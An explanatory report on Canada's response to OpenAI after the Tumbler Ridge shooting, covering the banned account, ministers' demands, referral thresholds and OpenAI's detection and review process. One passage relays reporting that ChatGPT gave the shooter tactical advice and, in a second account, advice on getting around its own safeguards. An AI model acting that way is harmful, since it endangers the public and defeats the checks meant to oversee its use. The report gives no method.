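# Canada's federal response to OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and the AI Safety Institute's review of the company's protocols

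## What did OpenAI know about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, and why did Ottawa step in?

In June 2025 OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, banned the account of a user who had been describing gun violence in conversations with it. Employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police, and the company decided against it. On February 10, 2026 the same user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. After the press revealed the company's earlier decision, Canadian federal ministers met its representatives and asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal research body, to review OpenAI's safety protocols. They chose to wait for the results before regulating. In June 2026 the government introduced a bill that would place duties on chatbot services.

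"Safety protocols" here means OpenAI's internal rules and systems for detecting and reviewing dangerous use, banning accounts and passing information to police. OpenAI makes a referral when it passes information to police on its own initiative. The referral threshold is the level of apparent danger at which it does so.

### The shooting

Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at the family home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. Six of the eight victims were children, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Bond (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR, in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, that around two dozen other people were injured. Some accounts give nine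 deaths because they count the shooter.

### What happened inside OpenAI in June 2025

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's account in a letter to the federal AI minister sixteen days after the shooting. According to the letter, an automated system detected the shooter's account and passed it to human review, where staff read flagged conversations and decide what to do. The reviewers considered whether the user had broken the company's usage policies and whether the account warranted a referral. They found a violation, and OpenAI shut the account down. On the referral, O'Leary wrote, "we did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold". BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* gives the company's stated reason for the ban as misuse of its models "in furtherance of violent activities".

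O'Leary did not mention the disagreement among the staff. The public learned of it from a Wall Street Journal report, which The Canadian Press (2026) relayed on February 20, ten days after the attack. According to a summary of the Journal's report by The Decoder, a technology news site, Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed alerting Canadian police. OpenAI has confirmed the general account, telling the Vancouver station 1130 NewsRadio that it had considered a referral but concluded that the activity did not point to "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

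It is less clear who made the decision. The Decoder attributes it to management, and Mother Jones (2026), a US magazine, to "company leaders". Fortune (2026), working from the same Journal report, describes the dozen staff members debating the question and deciding against a call themselves. If the reviewers made the decision, the company made a hard judgment that turned out terribly. If they asked for a call and their superiors refused, the company overruled the people closest to the evidence, who had read it correctly.

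Victims and their families are arguing the second version in court. Seven families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, and students, teachers and others who were at the school filed thirty more complaints on September 2. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team concluded that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force that also does local policing in much of British Columbia. The September complaints also allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled the recommendation.

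Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called this false. In a statement to Bond, Kwon said that Lehane had no part in the original decision, that the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon rather than Lehane, and that political and public relations considerations play no role. The statement, as Bond quotes it, does not settle whether the investigators recommended a call. No court has tested the allegations, and the plaintiffs make the claim about Lehane only "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but cannot yet prove.

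Both sides may be right on the most important point, because OpenAI's threshold required a threat to be both credible and imminent. The finding that the plaintiffs attribute to the investigators concerns credibility, and the words they quote include nothing about when an attack might come. The attack came eight months later. Reviewers could therefore have believed that the user was dangerous, and the company could still have followed its rule by not calling police. If so, the fault lies mainly in the rule. OpenAI has since moved some way towards this view. O'Leary wrote that the company had revised its criteria in the intervening months and would refer the same account to police if it found it today. Altman went further in a letter to the town in the spring, saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted police.

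### The second account and the first contact with police

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system meant to catch people who return after a ban, including those it had removed for violent activity, but the system missed her. O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the second account only after the shooter's name had become public, and then gave it to law enforcement.

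The user's second account makes the June decision look worse than it would on its own. A ban with no referral can protect the public only if losing access to the chatbot reduces the danger. She lost access only until she registered again, and OpenAI, the one organisation that had seen the warning signs, lost track of her.

OpenAI first contacted the RCMP after the attack and describes this as proactive, but the provincial government's account is somewhat different. OpenAI already had a meeting scheduled with provincial officials for February 11, the day after the shooting, and the province says the company did not mention its concerns about the shooter's use of ChatGPT, 1130 NewsRadio reported. The province says OpenAI asked provincial officials for an RCMP contact the following day, again without telling them that it might hold evidence. There may be an innocent explanation, since the people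 who attend scheduled policy meetings are not usually the people who search account records, and a company might reasonably prefer to take evidence straight to investigators.

### What has come out about the conversations

For seven months after the shooting, almost nobody outside OpenAI and the police could check the company's judgment, because the shooter's chats were secret. As of late February, OpenAI had not shared their contents with the public or the Canadian government, according to BetaKit. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said on September 21 that the company had also refused the province's request for the records, as she announced the province's own lawsuit against OpenAI. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the suit's central claim: "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That claim is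 about what the police would have done with the information, and nothing yet public shows whether it is true.

Three days later, Mother Jones published the first report on the contents of both ChatGPT accounts. Its author, Mark Follman, said in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history and spoken to several people who knew about the matter. He described long violent fantasies about mass killing, discussions of firearms and explosives, talk of becoming notorious, and uploaded images of violence and self-harm. According to Follman, ChatGPT sometimes refused to engage but at other times gave tactical advice, and in the second account it also gave advice on avoiding its own safeguards. A second article, in November, contained more exchanges about weapons.

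Follman reported that OpenAI closed the first account in June 2025 because the user had asked for advice about mass-killing scenarios set in a well-known, real shopping mall. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026) repeats this. If this is correct, the reviewers saw more than violent fiction with no setting, although the mall was not the place she attacked and naming it did not show when an attack would happen. This would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that the case did not meet the "credible" part of its threshold, but would have little effect on whether it met the "imminent" part.

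There is reason to question the reporting, since Follman's sources are anonymous and OpenAI declined to answer his questions. But in the coverage so far, the company has not called anything in the articles invented, and a federal judge has since treated much of the material as already public. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the Northern District of California ruled on OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs sealed in the lawsuits. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, the RCMP investigation and a US statute on stored communications. Corley found none of these sufficient, noting that the RCMP had not asked for sealing and that the province opposed it. She ordered the logs released on December 8, apart from conversations about making explosives or other weapons, according to The Canadian Press.

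Corley also said a central issue in the cases was how ChatGPT responded to someone "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". If she did so in her first account, that would be important in judging the June review, but the reporting on the ruling doesn't specify which account it was.

The conversation logs can show what OpenAI's reviewers could have read, but not what they wrote to one another about it or who made the final decision. OpenAI also has not disclosed whether its systems ever flagged the shooter's second account. The company says it was unaware of that account until after the shooting, but an automated system can flag a conversation without anyone connecting it to a banned user. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and the company is challenging the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging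 B.C. privacy order* (2026). In March, the province's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, ordered an inquest that will examine the role of AI, the source of the weapons and the state of mental health care in remote areas, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

The federal government knew little more than the public. When the September article appeared, the AI minister's office said that he "was not previously aware of the specific conversations" in it. The RCMP said that every company it had approached for information in the investigation had complied, so the police may well have had the logs for months while the minister dealing with OpenAI had not seen them.

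### Why the question went to Ottawa

The Journal's report forced the issue. On Monday, February 23, Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, summoned OpenAI's safety team to explain its protocols and its threshold for escalating threats, as Osman (2026), in *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, reported. Three other ministers joined him at the meeting the next day:

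- Marc Miller, Minister of Identity and Culture, whom the government expected to handle its planned measures on online harms.
- Sean Fraser, Minister of Justice and Attorney General, who is responsible for the criminal law.
- Gary Anandasangaree, Minister of Public Safety, whose portfolio includes the RCMP.

The list largely explains why this did not stay a provincial matter. The killings happened in British Columbia, and the province has pursued OpenAI harder than anyone, but criminal law in Canada is federal, and so is the police force that would have taken the call. Sharma, the provincial attorney general, acknowledged this in September by writing to ask the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable. In February, Ottawa was already drafting privacy and online harms legislation but had not decided whether it would cover chatbots.

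The larger reason was that the June decision on whether to warn Canadian police about a possible killer had depended on a threshold that a company in California wrote for itself and its own employees applied. "Of course a failure occurred here," Solomon told reporters on February 25 (Taylor, 2026, *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge*). Solomon said the government wanted to be sure that any company with the chance to alert police would take it. One company's apology or improved procedure cannot meet that demand, because it applies to all companies. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond more bluntly that the only people examining these safety systems are people who profit from them.

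OpenAI has a reasonable argument for being cautious about referring users to police. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, most of them have no violent intentions, and a low threshold would send police to many users who had only written something dark. O'Leary's letter cites users' privacy as a reason for the company's caution. But this argument concerns where the threshold should be, and it doesn't show that OpenAI should be the one to set it. A government weighing the same privacy and risk might choose the same threshold, but it would at least have to defend its choice in public. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called for a single national threshold for reporting such users to police, Fortune reported in April.

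## What did ministers demand of OpenAI, and what has the company done?

Federal ministers met with OpenAI twice. On February 24, four of them met the company's representatives in Ottawa and heard nothing new. On March 4, Solomon spoke to Sam Altman by video and then announced a list of commitments. Later accounts sometimes conflate the two meetings. According to a Senate of Canada transcript, Pierre Moreau, who represents the government in the Senate, told senators that the four ministers had met OpenAI, then immediately described demands that Solomon had announced after the Altman call.

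OpenAI made several promises in a public letter between the meetings, but the public has only Solomon's description of most of what resulted from the call. This difference affects how firm each promise is.

### The Ottawa meeting of February 24

OpenAI had already defended its June decision in public when Solomon summoned the company on Monday, February 23, the Lethbridge Herald (2026) reported. The ministers wanted to know what would change. They and Parliamentary Secretary Taleeb Noormohamed met the company's representatives on Tuesday evening, and Solomon said afterwards that they had expressed their "disappointment". CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026) reports his reason, which was that OpenAI had brought no "substantial new safety measures". The company promised to return with "concrete proposals".

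Because the RCMP was still investigating, the ministers asked about OpenAI's rules for calling the police without discussing the details of the shooting, the one case where they knew those rules had failed. This was probably right, since politicians should keep out of a live police investigation, but it meant they had to take the company's account of June 2025 largely on trust.

The next day Solomon warned that the government could turn to legislation if OpenAI did not quickly set out "concrete" actions, Boynton (2026) reported in *Minister ‘disappointed’ in OpenAI, but why is AI regulation taking years?* Solomon said several times that week that all options were on the table. A senator later quoted a blunter version back to him: "protect our children or the hammer comes down".

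The government's threat to legislate wasn't very strong, because it had no bill on chatbots ready and had made the prospect of one depend on how well OpenAI responded. That gave OpenAI more reason to offer something quickly than to offer anything it would find hard to do.

### OpenAI's letter of February 26

O'Leary's letter arrived two days after the meeting. Part of it described changes that OpenAI had made months earlier, including looser referral criteria and the use of mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. Ministers could not take credit for those. The new promises came under four headings:

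- **Referral criteria.** OpenAI would work with the Canadian government and experts to keep improving them. O’Leary named "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement" as part of this work.
- **Police contacts.** It would set up direct points of contact with Canadian law enforcement, which O'Leary said the ministers had requested.
- **Local help.** ChatGPT would direct people in distress to support in their own country or region, such as a local helpline, when it knew where they were.
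- **Returning users.** OpenAI would get better at catching people who open new accounts after a ban, starting with those who pose the highest risk. It would also reassess from time to time the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence.

The promise about automated thresholds got little attention but could matter as much as the others. Human reviewers can refer only the conversations the software sends them, so a broad referral rule does little good if the software sends too few. O'Leary promised to assess the thresholds periodically but did not say that OpenAI would lower them.

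O'Leary also offered to help bring industry and local groups together to write best practices for referrals. The offer fell well short of the national threshold Eby wanted, with consequences for any company that failed to report. He called the letter "cold comfort" for the people of Tumbler Ridge. He gave the company some credit for coming forward after the attack, saying "They didn't try to cover it up after the fact", but called the failure to report "a colossal, horrific mistake".

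Solomon replied on February 27. According to Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI’s changes after Tumbler Ridge*, he complained that OpenAI had not given "a detailed plan for how these commitments will be implemented in practice". He asked how human reviewers make decisions and apply the thresholds, whether they took proper account of the Canadian context, and how the company weighs privacy against public safety.

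The complaint was fair. O'Leary gave no dates or targets, and most of the promises were to continue, strengthen or expand something OpenAI already did, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether the company had broken one. The police contact is the exception, because an outsider could check whether it exists.

### The call with Altman on March 4

Solomon requested the call so that the letter would lead to what he called "concrete action". Global News' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman to meet AI minister, B.C. premier over safety changes* reported that the call would be held by video on the Wednesday afternoon and that Altman and Eby planned to speak separately on Thursday. Altman had not yet commented publicly on the shooting.

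The best record of the result is Solomon's own statement. Ernst quoted most of it in *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*, published by Tumbler RidgeLines, the town's local news site. When senators questioned him about AI on April 14, Solomon said he had made "five important requests" of Altman, according to the session's transcript, the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The table compares the letter with his two accounts.

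| Measure | O'Leary's letter, February 26 | Solomon's statement, March 4 | Solomon in the Senate, April 14 | Did OpenAI confirm it at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contact with the RCMP | Promised, with "Canadian law enforcement authorities" | Agreed | Named | Yes, in the letter |
| Canadian experts in hard cases | Canadian experts to advise on the criteria, not on individual cases | **New:** OpenAI will "assess how" to include them | Named, as a demand that OpenAI have them | Not specifically |
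| Retroactive review of flagged accounts | Absent | **New:** Altman "confirmed they are undertaking" it | Named, covering the past year | Not specifically |
| Local help for people in distress | Promised | Agreed | Not named | Yes, in the letter |
| Report on systems for spotting high-risk and repeat offenders | Better detection promised, but no report | **New:** a "full report" | Not named | Better detection only |
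| Access for the institute | Absent | **New:** Solomon will ask the institute to examine OpenAI's "model" | Named, covering its safety protocols | Not specifically |

Solomon spoke of five requests but named only four in that answer. The fifth may have been local help or the report on detection systems, both of which appear in his March statement.

BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* said that Altman's commitments seemed to "closely mirror" those in the letter. Altman was repeating the commitments on RCMP contact and local help, but the retroactive review was new. It was also the most substantial commitment Solomon obtained, because it could identify someone dangerous whom OpenAI had already seen and decided not to report. Every other measure concerned future users or procedures.

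The other additions were less firm. In the March statement, OpenAI promised only to "assess how" it would include Canadian privacy, mental health and law enforcement experts, which it could do without ever including them. Solomon described a stronger commitment when he spoke. CBC News' *OpenAI CEO expressed 'horror and responsibility' over ChatGPT's ties to Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reports that on the day of the call he said Altman had agreed to let Canadian experts into the company's safety office. In April, he told senators that the government had demanded Canadian mental health and legal experts for cases that OpenAI might escalate. The written version probably deserves the most weight, since ministers' offices tend to choose their words more carefully on paper.

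The institute's role changed in a similar way. On March 4, Solomon said he would ask the institute to review OpenAI's protocols, but he did not list the review among the things Altman had agreed to. In the Senate, he said that OpenAI had to "open up the door" to the institute. By then he was saying that the review had begun, as CTV News' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* reported.

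An OpenAI spokesperson told BetaKit that Altman and Solomon had discussed the steps the company was taking, including stronger referral criteria and more attention to "country and community context", but did not specifically confirm the retroactive review. Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols* also noted that it had no confirmation from the company. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported the next day that OpenAI would not comment on the request, though Solomon said Altman had told him the reassessments were already under way.

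There is little reason to think Solomon misreported the call. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has disputed his account, and a company that could expect lawsuits had good reason to say little about users it might have failed to report. But if the review never took place, or covered much less than Solomon described, there is no public statement by OpenAI that anyone could use to hold the company to account.

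Solomon also told Altman that the people of Tumbler Ridge deserved an apology. He said he "absolutely" supported Eby's request for one, according to paNOW's *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026). Altman apologized in his April letter to the town.

### Why Ottawa wanted a direct line to the RCMP

A direct line to the RCMP appears important because, Solomon told the Senate, OpenAI's system "reported to the FBI", the US federal police agency. Ministers therefore insisted that the system report directly to local law enforcement.

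If that is right, a lower threshold alone might not have got a warning to Tumbler Ridge quickly. If OpenAI had decided in June 2025 to refer the account, the information might have gone first to an American agency, which would then have had to recognise that the user was in Canada and pass it on. This would also fit the province's claim that OpenAI had to ask provincial officials for an RCMP contact two days after the shooting, since a company with a working channel to the force would be unlikely to need one.

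There is no public confirmation that the channel now exists. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on April 28, describes notifying "law enforcement" when conversations show an imminent and credible risk to others, but mentions neither Canada nor the RCMP. This is weak evidence that OpenAI hasn't kept its promise, because the post describes worldwide policy and a company could easily set up a named contact at a police force without announcing it. OpenAI has probably done so, since it would take little effort, but the public can't check.

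### What became of the retroactive review

It is not publicly known how many accounts OpenAI re-examined in its retroactive review, how many met its newer criteria, how many it passed to the RCMP, or whether it finished the review.

Even the scope of the request is uncertain. Solomon's statement refers to "previously flagged cases". Osman said the request covered every message that OpenAI had flagged in the past year, and Solomon later told senators that the company had to look again at its past year. None of these accounts makes clear whether OpenAI was to check users everywhere or only those in Canada. A review limited to Canada would make sense, since the RCMP could do little about users in other countries, but it would be much smaller than "every message" suggests.

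The result would also help anyone setting a national threshold, before they choose one. OpenAI has said that its newer criteria would have caught the shooter's first account. Running those criteria over a year of old decisions would show how many other people they catch. If they caught five, the new rule would look like a modest correction, but if they caught five thousand, either OpenAI had been leaving many dangerous people unreported or the new rule wrongly marks many users as dangerous.

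Even a well-run review of old conversations has limits. Criteria that still depend on imminent risk are hard to apply ten months later, because whatever the user was threatening has usually either happened or not. Solomon addressed this by asking OpenAI to identify the cases it would have referred at the time under the new standards and report them promptly. The Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after the ban, so old warnings can still matter. But police would receive a batch of old tips with little to show which were still urgent.

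The review also covers only what OpenAI's systems had already flagged, so it would not catch a dangerous user they had missed. If the systems never flagged the shooter's second account, for instance, a similar review in January 2026 would not have covered it.

### The other promises

OpenAI has at least described something that matches its promise on local help. In the April post, the company wrote that ChatGPT "surfaces localized crisis resources" and, in the most serious cases, directs people to emergency help. It didn't say what had changed since February, or what a user in a small Canadian town would now see. O'Leary had presented the measure as an expansion of an existing commitment, so it is hard to tell what is new. Still, this is one of the easier promises to test, since anyone in Canada could try it.

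There is less evidence that OpenAI uses Canadian experts. O'Leary told ministers in February that mental health and behavioural experts help the company with difficult cases, and OpenAI repeated this in April. It also listed psychologists, psychiatrists, and civil liberties and law enforcement experts among those who guide its work. OpenAI did not say whether any of them were Canadian, and it has published no result of the assessment that Solomon announced.

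OpenAI says it has improved how it handles people who return after a ban. Vennavally-Rao reported in September that the company had previously listed better detection of repeat violators among the safeguards it had strengthened. In the April post, OpenAI said that a ban may extend to a user's other accounts and that it takes steps to stop new ones. It also had a system for this before the shooting, and that system failed. OpenAI has not published how many banned users try to come back, what share it catches, or how long it takes to catch them, so outsiders cannot judge whether the new system is better.

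Solomon said OpenAI would provide a "full report" on these systems, which might contain such figures. No version is public, but Solomon did not promise to publish it, so OpenAI may still have delivered it. Publishing a detailed account of how the company catches banned users would help those users avoid detection, but a version without the technical detail could still give the figures.

When British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, Attorney General Sharma said the company had not taken meaningful steps to address the concerns of survivors, families and the community, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Sharma was announcing a lawsuit and had an interest in judging the company harshly. The suit seeks a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence. If the province won, a judge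 could enforce that order. Neither O'Leary's letter nor Solomon's statement mentions any penalty for breaking the promises made to Ottawa.

### The first referral figure

OpenAI released its first notable number on October 30, in a post announcing new protections for teenagers. It said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not break the figure down by place or outcome and gave no way to check it. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for the figure.

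So the number of referrals to the RCMP is unknown and could be zero. Without a figure for an earlier quarter, nobody can tell whether the looser criteria led OpenAI to contact the police more often. The company also did not say whether the total included old cases from the retroactive review.

Two hundred referrals in a quarter is a little over two a day worldwide. Solomon told senators in April that "these companies" go through 2.5 billion messages a day. If that is roughly right for ChatGPT, OpenAI made about one referral for every billion messages. This suggests that the newer criteria have not produced the large number of police reports that critics of a low threshold might fear, though it doesn't show whether OpenAI referred the right cases.

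OpenAI publishes much more exact figures for other kinds of reports and requests. In mid-November, its *Trust & transparency* page listed 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US organisation, between January and June 2026. For the same months, it listed government requests to OpenAI for information, including 146 for the content of users' conversations and other material, 620 for other data, and 28 emergency requests. The page had no count of the cases in which OpenAI went to the police on its own initiative, which the ministers had been asking about.

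OpenAI says it will publish a Community Safety Report every six months, with relevant data and anonymised examples. The first will appear in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The plan is the clearest step so far towards the transparency O'Leary mentioned in February. However, the first report will cover only the second half of 2026, so if OpenAI carried out the retroactive review in the spring, as Altman's reported remark to Solomon implies, the results could be left out unless the company decides to add them.

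### Changes that go beyond the March list

In the same October post, OpenAI announced restrictions that Solomon had not listed in March. Whatever a user's age or reason for asking, ChatGPT will hold back more of the specifics when someone brings up earlier massacres or their perpetrators. It will answer more cautiously when recent conversations contain warning signs of violence. It will also be able to end a chat with someone who seems fixated on hurting others, and OpenAI may pause the account if that keeps happening. The company said these changes would start to arrive within weeks but gave no specific dates.

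A user whose account is paused can open another, just as a banned user can. Since July, when OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence, it has alerted the parents if they have linked their account to the teenager's. Someone who knows the user then learns about the danger, even if the user opens another account and OpenAI never calls the police. The alerts don't cover adult users or teenagers whose parents haven't linked accounts, and those groups may well include many of the families a warning would help most.

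### Questions for the other AI companies

A user whom OpenAI bans can also move to a competitor's chatbot. Solomon seems to have recognised early that an agreement with one company would not be enough. On February 27 he said he would meet other AI companies operating in Canada to secure a "consistent and clear approach to escalation, local coordination, and youth protection" (Osman, 2026, *Minister to grill more AI companies over safety protocols*).

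Solomon told senators on April 14 that he had held one such conversation that morning, with senior leaders of Anthropic, the US company that makes the chatbot Claude, and that his staff had met the company the night before. Much of the senators' interest was in Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release because it could find weaknesses in computer systems. Solomon said the talks had also covered the questions he had put to OpenAI: how the company protects children, what its safety protocols are, and how it escalates dangerous cases.

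He called the discussions "very productive" but did not tell senators how Anthropic had responded or whether it had agreed to measures like those on the March list. There is no public sign that these meetings, or the industry talks O'Leary offered to help convene, have produced a common standard.

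## How does OpenAI decide when to call the police?

Software flags conversations that may involve violence, employees read them, and investigators examine the most worrying cases more closely before OpenAI decides whether to refer a case to the police. The company has published an outline of this process but not its detailed rules, so outsiders don't know how dangerous a user must appear to get from one step to the next. Most of the outline comes from OpenAI's April 2026 post on community safety, so some of it may not match how the system worked in June 2025.

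### Detection and human review

OpenAI uses several kinds of tool to scan what users write and how they behave. The simpler ones are blocklists, which catch particular terms or items, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. Neither helps much with a threat that someone has just thought up, so the company also uses classifiers, which are programs trained on examples to sort text into categories, and reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem before answering.

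A classifier typically gives each text a score, and someone at the company has to choose the score at which a conversation goes to staff. A lower threshold misses fewer dangerous users but sends staff more harmless text, such as crime fiction. O'Leary promised to reassess this kind of threshold from time to time.

OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that some content it should have blocked had got through, usually because a classifier "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing". The company was writing about blocking content in chats, not flagging users for review. The same mistake in flagging would be harder to notice, because nobody would read the conversation.

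OpenAI described its reviewers as "a small team" in August 2025 and as "trained personnel" in April 2026, without giving a number either time. They read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They need this context because a novelist and a person planning an attack can type the same sentence. They can then dismiss the case, give it low priority, find that the user broke the rules, or pass it on for closer review.

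Cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the overall risk using what OpenAI calls "structured criteria". The phrase suggests a fixed set of factors that every investigator must consider, which should make decisions more consistent than relying on general impressions. OpenAI has not published the criteria or how it weighs them.

Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Bond that the investigations team and the legal department both define and apply the standards for reporting users. Combining the two jobs makes sense because the people who handle cases are the first to see where a rule fails, but it also means that nobody independent checks the rule or its use. It is also unclear who makes the final decision. The September lawsuits allege that Altman is among those who approve referral decisions, and Kwon does not address this in the remarks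 Bond quotes.

### Bans, referrals and the steps in between

OpenAI bases a ban on whether the user broke its rules and a police referral on whether the user might hurt someone, so it can do either, both or neither. When reviewers find a serious enough violation, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately, and the user can appeal. Most bans for violence do not lead to a referral, and the shooter's ban did not.

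A banned user learns that OpenAI has noticed them, and the company can no longer see what they write unless it spots a new account. If OpenAI does not link the new account to the banned one, a human reviewer who receives a flag from it cannot see the user's earlier history, and so cannot consider the pattern of behaviour over time as reviewers are supposed to.

OpenAI has been adding measures for cases where the evidence may be too weak to justify calling the police. OpenAI says it consulted Moonshot, a group that works to prevent online violence, while developing features that alert parents to serious concerns. Constantin reports that the company is also working on alerts for parents when it pauses a teenager's account over repeated talk of violence. Adults will be able to name a trusted contact, but when OpenAI described that feature in April, it presented it as a way to get support to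 the user and did not mention danger to others.

When OpenAI makes a referral, the information may pass through other agencies before it reaches anyone who can act on it. In October the company pointed to a case in Brazil as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots. According to Rijo, relaying a news report that cited the BBC, OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. This fits what Solomon told senators about OpenAI reporting to the FBI, and it shows that the route can work.

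The same case shows how a referral can affect the person reported. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release in August with an electronic bracelet. He denies guilt through his lawyer, who says that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer typed and none of ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the police did not get the context that OpenAI's own reviewers are supposed to use when judging a message. That context could change the meaning of an apparent threat, for example if the chatbot had just proposed a crime story.

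Police can also ask OpenAI for user data. Under a policy that took effect on January 1, OpenAI (2026) discloses this data in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that an emergency poses a danger of death or serious injury. This only helps when the police already have a reason to ask.

### How the criteria changed

OpenAI has described its June 2025 test in two ways. O'Leary wrote of credible and imminent "planning", but a spokesperson spoke of a credible and imminent "risk", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The difference could change the outcome of a case, because someone can be a serious risk without writing anything a reviewer could identify as planning, such as a place, a weapon or a date. If the reviewers used O'Leary's wording, they applied the narrower test.

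OpenAI described its practice to users on August 26, 2025, about two months after it banned the shooter. It said it "may" refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It would not refer people who were a danger only to themselves, citing the privacy of ChatGPT conversations. Public pressure that summer was for OpenAI to report fewer users. Al-Sibai, writing for the technology site Futurism, reported that people were "incensed" to learn that the company scanned chats and might hand them to the police.

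OpenAI loosened its criteria at some point before February 2026. Reviewers can now recommend a referral to the police even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI also now writes that "we notify" the police in cases of imminent and credible risk, whereas it previously wrote that it "may" refer such cases. The new wording is firmer, but the company can still change it.

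OpenAI's test still uses the words "imminent" and "credible", but the evidence that can satisfy them has changed. Under a strict reading of the old test, reviewers had little reason to call an attack imminent if the user never mentioned a date. They can now infer imminence from other signs, which might include a growing fixation or an attempt to get a gun, though OpenAI has not said which signs count. In April, OpenAI wrote of a "potential risk of imminent and credible violence". Depending on the reviewer, that phrase could cover almost any frightening conversation or exclude most of them.

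The best evidence that the change is real is O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. If Follman's reporting on the chats is right, reviewers had some information about means and target but probably none about timing, which the newer criteria no longer require. However, OpenAI made the statement after eight people had died, when it could hardly have said anything else. The evidence would be stronger if reviewers who did not recognise the case had picked it out from similar ones.

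### What a lower threshold would catch, and what it would cost

Some arithmetic helps to explain why OpenAI, or anyone else, would hesitate to lower the threshold. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, 10 of whom are planning violence. A system for detecting them flags 9. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other users, a small share that amounts to about 10,000 false positives. Reviewers then have to consider all the flagged users, fewer than one in a thousand of whom is planning violence.

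Suppose reviewers following a strict rule refer 80% of the true cases and 1% of the false ones to the police, who then receive about 7 true reports and 100 false ones. If a looser rule raises those rates to 95% and 5%, the police receive about 9 true reports and 500 false ones. The table adds two other changes the company could make.

| Invented setting | People for staff to review | True reports | False reports | False reports per true one |
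|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict referral rule | About 10,000 | About 7 | About 100 | About 14 |
| Looser referral rule | About 10,000 | About 9 | About 500 | About 58 |
| Strict rule, but a more sensitive detector that catches all 10 and wrongly flags 0.5% | About 50,000 | 8 | About 500 | About 63 |
| Better reviewers, who pass on 95% of true cases and 1% of false ones | About 10,000 | About 9 | About 100 | About 12 |

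Before rounding, the looser rule adds 1.35 true reports and 400 false ones, or roughly 300 extra false reports for each extra person who was really planning an attack. Whether that is justified depends a great deal on how the police respond. Accepting 300 false reports for a good chance to stop a mass shooting seems reasonable if police can settle most reports by checking their records and having a short conversation. It is much harder to defend if each report means armed officers at the door or weeks in custody. OpenAI sets the threshold but has little control over the police response, which is one reason to involve the police in setting it.

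The more sensitive detector is the only change in the table that gives the tenth person any chance of reaching a reviewer, but it requires staff to read five times as many cases for one extra true report.

Better reviewers are the best option in the table because they find more dangerous users without reporting more harmless ones. A looser rule always reduces one kind of mistake by increasing the other, while more skill, time or information can reduce both. This is presumably why OpenAI brought mental health and behavioural experts into difficult cases, though nobody outside the company knows how much they have helped.

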